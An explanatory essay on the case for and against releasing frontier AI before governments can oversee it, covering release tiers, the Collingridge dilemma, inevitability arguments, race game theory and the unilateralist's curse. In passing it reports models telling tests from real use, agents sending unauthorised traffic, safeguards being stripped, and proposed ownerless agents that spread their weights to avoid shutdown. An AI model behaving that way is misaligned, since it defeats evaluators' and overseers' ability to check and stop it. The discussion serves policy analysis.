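# Arguments for and against releasing AI capabilities before governments can oversee them

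## What counts as release, and what oversight requires

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, build general-purpose AI models, which are programs that can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. In most countries, the company that builds such a model also decides when other people may use it, often before any government has examined the model or has a way to restrict it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices law. Defenders of early release commonly say that the capability will exist whatever one company does. Critics answer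 that putting it into use is what makes it ordinary and hard to withdraw.

People on the two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "release" and "oversight" to mean different things. "Release" can mean a trial with three partner firms or publishing a file that anyone can download, and "oversight" can mean a law, a testing laboratory or someone able to shut the system down.

### Capability, system and infrastructure

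A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or drafting a contract. Bengio and colleagues define the term as what something can do, and how well, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter a lot because a model alone only turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models joined to other components, such as a chat window, a web browser or the means to run code. People call a system an agent if it pursues a goal over many steps with little human help.

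The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, so a government that has tested only the model has not yet tested the system people will use. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that the supporting software around a model can bring out abilities in manipulation, deception and hacking.

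Infrastructure is whatever lets a system act in the world. It includes computers, networks and data centres and, for an agent, accounts, payment services and proofs of identity. An AI that runs a store, as one does for Andon Labs, needs a way to pay suppliers as much as it needs a capable model. Different people control each layer. The developer controls the model, whoever assembles the system picks its tools, and banks and cloud companies decide whom to serve. So a government with no control over a model may still have influence over the bank, and a capability can exist without anyone connecting it to a bank account.

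### The degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI systems, ranging from fully closed, through staged and hosted access, to downloadable and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale, which separates the right to send requests to a model from the right to retrain it for one's own purposes. Four steps are enough to show who keeps control, and the first is not a release.

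That first step is internal use. A developer sets a model to work on its own code, research or data and gives no outsider access, so a "fully closed" model can still be in active use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies running "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and granting internal systems permissions that no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Only the developer can monitor, restrict or shut down such a system, and regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves that it exists. Developers do not always use this position well. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in internal tests in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

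Whether the law covers internal use depends partly on how it uses the word "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety group Apollo Research, found that most legal uses of the word can be read to cover more than public release, and that some cover internal use outright. A rule about deployment may therefore apply to a model that no customer has used.

The next step is access for selected partners: auditors, trusted customers, security teams, and sometimes a government's own testers. The developer knows who each user is, can log what they do, and can end their access. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which the group gradually grows, as a way to find malfunctions before a model is widely available. The partners gain some power to check the developer's work but cannot overrule the developer. If the developer gives them the model itself, it must trust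 every recipient not to share it. Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant for approved researchers, leaked to the public in 2023.

With hosted public access, anyone may use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on computers that the developer or its host controls. This approach is usually called *structured access*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane and describes its purpose as letting the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The host can also correct a fault for every user at once. In principle, the developer keeps nearly all the control it had before release.

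In practice this control is weaker. The users are now strangers, and some of them work hard to get around the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations notes that people had defeated ChatGPT's within a day of its launch. Control also depends on keeping the model's *weights* secret. These are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them has the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer may also be unwilling to switch off a popular model, even if it can.

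The last step is to release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer can then no longer monitor, restrict or recall the model. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make people install it. Retraining can remove the safeguards for as little as $200, according to one estimate cited by the Centre for Future Generations. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licences do not restore control either, and they mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

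Even after a model is released, the price of hardware limits who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, meaning who can use it in practice. In early 2025, the paper put the cost of the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. A cloud company can close the account of someone who rents hardware, but it has no such control over someone who owns it.

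### The three parts of oversight

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different groups, with no structure connecting them. Companies build systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can examine systems and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their borders. The paper also distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone is able to monitor or halt a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should.

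Full government oversight requires legal authority over a system, the technical ability to test it, and the practical ability to stop it. In some other industries, governments have most of this early. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. In both cases, officials can see what is happening well before the public is exposed.

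A government can have one part of oversight without the others. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using those models internally. It does not require them to share the evaluation data behind the summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it for independent verification. The state can therefore demand the summaries but must largely take them on trust. Britain in mid-2025 was closer to the opposite position. It had an institute with the skill to test frontier models but, as Özcan and colleagues note, no targeted framework for those with open weights. Even a government with both a good law and the ability to test models cannot recall weights once they have been released.

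Governments already have some authority over AI, since ordinary law applies to it as to anything else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it a fallacy to equate the absence of formal governance with the absence of oversight. It gives the example of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program on the early internet in 1988 and was convicted under existing criminal law. Where rules are unclear, courts fall back on contract, tort and criminal law. But prosecution comes after the damage, and it would not have recalled Morris's program. The prospect of prosecution may make a developer more careful, but it doesn't give officials a chance to test the system beforehand.

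"Before governments can oversee them" can mean before any specific law applies, before officials can find out what the system does, or before anyone could stop it. These problems have different remedies. If no law applies, a legislature can pass one. If officials can't test the system, they need staff, money and access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, there may be no way to stop the system, so what a government can still do later depends on the degree of release. It also depends on which government is meant, because a model hosted in one country can have users in many others, whose officials may have authority over the users but not the host.

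### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call governments' difficulty in keeping up with technology the *pacing problem*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his earlier and fuller account, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is accelerating while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, regulations become rigid and courts move slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others get no meaningful oversight.

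The American Copyright Act of 1976 is a good example of an obsolete law. Its drafters tried to keep it neutral between technologies, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how home video recorders and later digital streaming led to disputes that nobody had foreseen. The article views judges more favorably than Marchant does, arguing that courts applying broad statutes usually respond faster than legislatures. The two views are compatible, since a court can be faster than Congress and still much slower than a software company.

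Legislating sooner may not solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young and still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that harms are hard to foresee early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products, use it widely and arrange their affairs around it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to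 serious harm.

Each side of the argument about early release relies on one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Those who favour release rely on the first half. They argue that if nobody can foresee a system's effects from inside a laboratory, people have to use it in order to learn, and rules written beforehand will rest on guesses. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma, and describes the worry about premature rules as the risk of freezing early assumptions into law. Recent experience gives that worry some support. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

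Those who favour restraint argue that by the time the evidence is in, firms and public services will depend on the technology and it will be too disruptive to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues that early design choices shape what later governance can achieve, and that the opportunity to set up an effective framework may not last indefinitely. With open weights, the problem arises even if society never comes to depend on them, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

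The first half can also support the case against release. The Centre for Future Generations also starts from the premise that dangerous capabilities may emerge only after deployment, but it concludes that states should step in earlier, before anyone develops the riskiest systems. Whether this uncertainty is a reason to try something or to wait depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it.

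Collingridge did not regard his dilemma as hopeless. Genus and Stirling show that he wanted decisions to be *corrigible*, or open to correction once errors come to light. He also recommended keeping a range of technical options open and managing entrenchment as it develops. Applied to AI, these recommendations can conflict. Corrigibility favours hosted access over open weights, since a host can withdraw or repair a model. But keeping options open means not relying on a few hosted models from a few firms, and people hope open weights will prevent that reliance.

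The question is whether a developer is justified in giving other people access to a new AI capability before their governments have the authority to restrict it, the ability to test it and the practical means to stop it.

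## The argument that the capability will exist anyway

The most common defence of early release rests on a prediction about other people. If a careful developer holds a system back, someone else will soon build and release one like it. The public will then face the dangers anyway, and will miss only the benefits of having had the careful developer go first. Laid out in steps, this *inevitability argument* runs as follows:

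1. The capability will arrive whatever this developer does.
2. This developer's release therefore adds little harm.
3. By going first, this developer can do some good that a later, less careful developer would not.
4. Waiting for governments to acquire oversight would forfeit that good.
5. So this developer should release now.

A person can accept every step of this argument and still think the capability is dreadful and wish that nobody had it. A critic therefore has to show that the developer's own choice makes a difference, not just list the system's dangers.

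### What "anyway" has to mean

"Anyway" can mean that the capability will exist eventually, at about the same time, or in about the same form. The argument holds only if all three are true, but the evidence people offer for it mostly supports the claim that the capability will exist eventually.

Releasing a capability adds little harm only if it would have come anyway, about as soon, and in a form about as hard to control. For example, someone will probably build a model eventually that can find flaws in the software banks run on. But if the next developer is five years behind, releasing such a model now gives thieves five extra years to use it and leaves banks and regulators five fewer years to prepare. Release may add harm even if the next developer is only a month behind. If that developer would offer only hosted access and the first developer publishes the weights, the release creates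 copies that cannot be recalled and would not otherwise have existed.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, blames some of the confusion on people treating any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. They conclude that if nobody can stall AI forever, stalling it would gain no time. *The inevitability fetish* separates three claims that people often conflate: that nobody can stop a technology, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should speed it up.

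The premise that release adds little harm is also in some tension with the premise that going first does some good. If a rival will release an equally capable and equally well-guarded model next month, this developer's release adds at most a month of harm and a month of good. To claim a larger benefit, the defender has to name something the careful developer would do that lasts after the rival arrives, such as giving banks time to repair their software. The argument therefore depends more on the measured lags between developers than on whether the technology is inevitable in the long run.

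### Who calls it inevitable, and what they infer

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the boldest version of this argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. They argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it.

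People who make this argument point out that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. By one estimate, the computing power to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also argue that bans fail when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years.

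This is good evidence that very useful technologies come to exist, but weaker evidence about when. A five-year delay would matter a great deal to a government still writing its first AI law, because five years is longer than the time since OpenAI trained GPT-4. The evidence about form is weaker still. Barnett and colleagues mention that early civilisations all invented writing but put it on clay, papyrus, bamboo or bark, depending on where they lived. They also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology's use. They see human cloning as a real exception, which they explain by saying that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

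Even if a technology is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed it up. Barnett and colleagues therefore also argue that full automation will bring so much wealth and medical progress that sooner is better. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, objects that they give this claim only a paragraph and a half and no evidence. The writer agrees that economic forces shape societies, but argues that speeding up leaves people less time to adapt, and that those who build the technology are not "innocent agents of gravity". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks that talk of inevitability mostly excuses the people accelerating the technology, and that societies have steered technology before. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, adds that humanity coordinates poorly now but that this can change, and that a civilisation better at acting deliberately could choose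 among the technologies open to it.

Anthropic has given a more modest version of this argument as its reason for working at the frontier. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that the path to transformative AI "was laid out ahead of us", though he also called what happens inside these systems "inherently very scary". Anthropic's argument supports building frontier models, but releasing them needs further justification, because a company can study a model, or use it to improve its safety methods, without selling it.

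Dean Ball makes a prediction at least as strong but draws a very different conclusion. In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay on his site Hyperdimensional, he predicts "self-sovereign" AI agents, a term he takes from the researcher Dawn Song. Such an agent would spread its weights across several computing providers, pay its own bills and have no owner, so nobody could easily shut it down. Ball calls their arrival inevitable. He argues that customers want many of the abilities these agents need, and that nobody can make every AI company align its models, meaning give them aims that suit people.

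Ball does not conclude that anyone should release these agents. He has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of them, and he thinks such acts may one day count as crimes, "or at least grave sins". He treats only the agents' existence as settled. He thinks that whether they support themselves by honest work or by theft will depend on the institutions people build, so he devotes much of the essay to designing one.

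Ball proposes that every agent carry a permanent, unique identifier, like a Social Security number. If someone sent an agent to order goods, the seller could trace it to that person, who would be responsible for any negligence or misuse. Agents without owners would also have identifiers. If one committed crimes, businesses could refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. One variant would tie the identifier to the model family, so that enough crimes by copies of one model would shut out all its ownerless copies. AI agents that work on their successors would then have a reason to make those successors behave. Ball opposes a complete ban because it would leave even harmless agents with no way to earn a living except crime. People would have to identify themselves to rent large amounts of computing power, but they could still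 speak anonymously online.

The scheme has some leverage over ownerless agents because large models are expensive to run, so such an agent must keep finding money. But an agent that stole enough, or paid someone to lend it an identity, might evade the scheme, and Ball admits that nobody is close to building such a system. He also doubts that any regulation, including a ban on open-weight models, could prevent self-sovereign agents, and he thinks people should plausibly want more open-weight models to defend themselves. He therefore gives some support to releasing tools for defence, but none to the idea that a capability's inevitability excuses whoever releases it first.

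### Whether anyone can slow a technology down

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the prediction that the capability will exist anyway. Grace observes that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could, and lists some that she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed greatly out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries with quite different cultures held back from human cloning without any explicit agreement. Technologies can also go undeveloped when no one objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

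Grace thinks people expect too little of coordination because they picture a world government or a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. If a kind of AI were likely to kill its makers along with everyone else, spreading that knowledge might stop most people from building it. Where people disagree about the danger, stigma and similar local laws in many places could also help prevent it from being built.

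Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning pays off too slowly to tempt anyone. AI has no obvious substitute and pays off quickly, so it may be more like encryption than cloning. This is a fair argument against hoping to stop AI for good, but a much weaker one against delaying it, which Barnett and colleagues accept is possible. The two sides disagree more about whether a delay of a few years matters than about what people can do.

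Delay also harms people. Grace cites the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A to show that societies do restrain valuable technologies. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example also shows that restraint can last thirty years and do terrible harm, so people who want early release have good reason to bring it up.

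### The version based on rivalry with China

A popular form of the inevitability argument is that if American companies wait for oversight, Chinese companies will not, and the world will get the same capability from an authoritarian state. Abiri (2025) collects statements of this view in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI warned the American government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Vice President Vance described a struggle between democratic and authoritarian models of governance and cautioned European allies against rules that might slow Western developers. Supporters of a failed proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that America would lose the race without it.

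The strongest version of the argument is that a country that leads can shape the standards that others adopt and later negotiate rules from a position of strength. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, if regulation slows developers substantially, and if the advantage of leading outweighs the dangers of dropping the rules. He doubts all three. As evidence that a lead may not last, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. To dispute that regulation slows developers substantially, he cites a pilot of an American government framework for managing AI risk, in which 67% of participants said that it streamlined their work. He also cites a study that found 15% more funding for financial-technology firms in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out products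 under a regulator's supervision.

His evidence about the lead is stronger than his evidence about regulation. A voluntary framework and a sandbox for financial firms provide little evidence of how much a frontier developer would lose by waiting for a government's permission. Test scores also measure only one kind of lead, since a country can be level on tests and well behind in computing power.

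If rivals catch up within months, holding a model back does not keep the capability out of the world for long. This supports the inevitability argument but undermines the argument from rivalry, which depends on release securing a lasting lead. Rivalry is also a better reason for a country to have a capability than to release it. A state that fears another state's AI could use its own companies' models in its laboratories and defences without offering them to the public, let alone publishing weights for its rival to download. A defender of release then has to show that a country needs widespread use to stay ahead, perhaps because sales pay for the next model.

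People often describe the rivalry as an arms race, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. Grace shows how that changes if building might destroy everyone. In her example, each side has ten units of wealth and building costs one. If one side alone builds and all goes well, it takes the other's ten. But if either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose their ten. The expected results for one side are:

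| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **This side builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **This side holds back** | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If the other builds, building loses less (6 instead of 10), and if the other holds back, holding back is better (0 instead of −1). Two sides that trust each other to hold back therefore have no reason to race. This result depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*p* on average, so below 45% it is better to build even if the other side holds back. Building when the other side builds yields −1 − 10*p*, against −10 for holding back, so above 90% it is better to hold back even if the other side builds.

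Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. The loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI system, so holding back would be attractive at much lower probabilities. But few releases carry any serious risk of destroying everybody. The old arms race better describes an ordinary new model, with a small *p* and a large commercial reward.

A richer model of hers lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety. One side does best by putting all its effort into safety rather than speed, even against a rival that does no safety work and might handle victory worse. This is because she assumes that half the benefit of the side's safety work passes to the rival, who is then less likely to cause a disaster. If safety work did not carry over, the side would lose this reason to choose safety over speed.

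Derek Parfit raised a different doubt about the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he accepted that secret weapons research might force each side to choose without knowing the other's choice. But each side could see what the other produced and deployed, and they repeatedly faced similar decisions, so one side's restraint could affect what the other did next. Releasing a model is a better subject for mutual restraint than research because release is public by definition, while training is fairly easy to hide.

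### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even a correct prediction may not excuse the person who acts on it. The best-known test case is by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In Williams's example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his family is suffering. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously.

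Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare. Williams thought they would find it obvious that George should accept, while many other people would doubt that accepting could be right at all. He traced the utilitarian answer to *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. It leaves out the ordinary idea that each person is specially responsible for his own acts. In Williams's companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot but offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one himself. Williams wrote that if Jim refused and the captain replied "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Likewise, if one AI developer holds back and another releases, the second has still made its own choice.

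Williams did not claim that outcomes never decide such cases, and he left open the possibility that Jim should shoot. A defender of early release can therefore argue that the stakes are high enough to outweigh a developer's scruples. But George's situation differs from a developer's in a way that weakens this defence. There is only one job, so George keeps the zealot out by taking it. An AI developer that releases a model usually keeps no one out. A less careful rival can release its own model the following month, and the public then has both. The developer's release therefore adds to the rival's instead of replacing it, unless going first somehow discourages the rival or protects people from its model.

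Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their consequences, but still found the excuse weaker than it looks. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), he discussed a scientist who takes up weapons research and Britain's sale of arms to South Africa. He noted that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could use the same excuse, since someone can always be found for the job. Glover argued that it is a mistake to look only at the job. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. The refusal may also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

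Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover called them *spirals*, in which the number of people who do something influences how many others do it. Each person who abandons a currency, for example, weakens everyone else's confidence in it. He admitted that side effects do not always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, and Glover was impatient with people who avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. Williams, too, thought that George was not prominent enough for his choice to set a precedent. A leading AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because competitors, customers and governments watch what it does, and it usually has other useful work to turn to.

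A weaker form of the excuse is that one contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, even though that fraction is too small to feel. A developer whose release speeds up its competitors by a few days is in much the same position if many other developers are doing the same.

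The harms of two equivalent releases may not add up, since either release alone would have put the capability into the world. Parfit discussed this kind of case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed. Given the other shot, neither makes the victim any worse off, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference alone. If two developers release similar models in the same week, each can truly say that the capability would have existed anyway, but only because the other developer released a model too.

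This removes the excuse but doesn't settle what a developer should do. If a rival is certain to release the capability, and releasing it first would let hospitals and banks protect themselves, then doing so reduces the harm, and anyone who cares about consequences has to count that in its favour.

### When every developer makes the same prediction

Acting on a forecast that rivals will release a capability can make the forecast come true. Suppose two developers would both prefer that neither release, but each expects the other to do so within a month, so both release. Each can then cite the other as proof that holding back would have been pointless, although neither would have released if it had expected the other to wait.

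This can happen even to people who want only the best outcome for everyone. Parfit described cases in which two people each do the best they can, given what the other does, and together produce only the third-best result. They would both have to change course to improve it, but the rule "do what is best, given what the other does" does not require them to, because neither can improve the result alone.

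*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because he decided he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the weapon offensively. He had guessed correctly that other scientists had noticed the same physics, but he misjudged how close Germany was to a weapon.

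Developers can escape this trap more easily if there are few of them. In a big city, everyone would travel faster if they all took the bus, but one driver who switches does not persuade the rest. Parfit thought that groups of nations or corporations are often small enough for one member's choice to affect what most of the others do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so if one of them publicly offers to wait as long as the others do, it may change the forecast they are all acting on. The offer will fail if even one developer intends to release regardless, because the capability will then exist whatever the others do. A developer that uses the inevitability argument should be able to name the rival that would not wait and explain how it knows.

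### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful releases will go ahead too often even if no developer is racing and all of them care only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, so whoever is most optimistic about the step decides for the rest.

Suppose that a certain release would do more harm than good, and give it a true value of −1. Five developers estimate the value separately, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases if its estimate is above zero. That requires overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time, so each developer has an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at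 least one releases is about 58%. In general, if each of *N* developers has a chance *p* of wrongly releasing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers who are just as careful, the chance rises to 82%.

The calculation partly supports the prediction that someone else will release the capability. If one of the five developers holds back, the chance that at least one of the other four releases it is still about 50%. But that is far from inevitable, and a developer that releases it because of the prediction raises the chance of harm from about 50% to 100%.

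The unilateralist's curse also gives a developer a reason to distrust its own optimism. It resembles what economists call the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if a developer wants to release something that several equally informed competitors have decided to withhold, it should wonder whether it has made the largest error.

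Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for the developers to pool their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share.

Another option is for each developer to allow for the curse on its own, as experienced bidders do by bidding less than they think an item is worth. If the values of possible releases also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, then two developers should release only when their estimates exceed 0.54, and four only when they exceed 1. For the release worth −1, this cuts the chance that at least one of four developers releases it from about 50% to about 9%. The developers don't have to communicate, but each has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and real estimates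 are seldom precise numbers.

The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most enthusiastic person will help. If the five developers left the decision to one of them chosen at random, the chance of the harmful release would fall from 58% to 16%. A majority vote would reduce it to about 3%, while a release truly worth +1 would still pass 97% of the time. Where a vote is impossible, each developer can imagine one and follow the likely result. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could agree on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

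Laws and public institutions can play the same role, so the curse gives even a well-meaning developer a reason to wait for oversight. But the paper notes that if each country decides for itself, the curse reappears among governments, and the country that thinks most highly of the technology is the most likely to allow it.

The figure of 58% depends on the developers' errors being independent. Frontier developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that at least one of the five goes wrong would be 16%, the same as for a single developer. The true figure presumably lies between the two. Commercial interest raises it, since a company that expects to profit from a release may interpret the evidence more favorably.

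The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it. Defenders of the inevitability argument disagree, because they think the same capability does less damage when a careful developer releases it first. They may be right, but each developer then has to judge how careful it is, and the one that most overrates its own care is the most likely to release first.

The curse is reversed in groups where any member can block a decision. If each of the five developers had a veto, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would mistakenly block a release worth +1. This is a serious problem for any plan that requires every government to approve a system before anyone may use it. It is also unclear who should have a vote. Limiting the vote to those able to release the system would exclude the people it would affect and any developers who thought the capability too dangerous to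 build.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act alone tend to do more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers seems to support this. The papers revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and he would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this example and reply that he might have won if the public had voted too, and that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also accept that unilateral action may have done good overall in societies that were too deferential to authority, because it offset that deference. AI companies are not obviously too deferential. Ellsberg was under heavy pressure to keep quiet, whereas a company with a finished model has investors and customers who want it on sale.

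## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something as good elsewhere. Anyone who argues that the capability will exist anyway should therefore be able to identify those people and estimate how long each would wait. A foreign intelligence agency might find another route within months. A hospital with a two-person security team might take years, and a teenager might have to wait until someone publishes a model that does the work for him.

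Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the usual framework for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the danger of an open model depends on its *substitutes*, the other models and tools with much the same capability. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what those substitutes already pose. A model that drafts convincing phishing emails adds little risk if a dozen free models already draft them, even if phishing itself does great damage.

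Developers have begun to ask whether a model would be more dangerous than existing ones before they release it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, though it may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results. The company Thinking Machines asked a similar question about its Inkling models, but its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds that a model's failure to advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is not enough to justify releasing it.

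These comparisons cover only the substitutes that exist on the day of the decision. A developer also needs to know whether a substitute will appear next month or in three years, and who will be able to use it.

### Three groups and four policies

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model of that problem. A laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and Commey asks which way of releasing it would leave society best off.

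Withholding a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might still steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a foreign company's model or *distil* a hosted model, which means training a new model on its answers. Opportunistic adversaries have few such options, and the main effect of public release is to let more of them act. The third group is defenders, who maintain software or protect organisations. They are numerous and scattered, and often lack the money and alternative means of access that sophisticated adversaries have.

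The laboratory can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, where it hosts the model or approves each user;
- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model for a while before everyone else;
- open weights with default safeguards, which a skilled user can strip out;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

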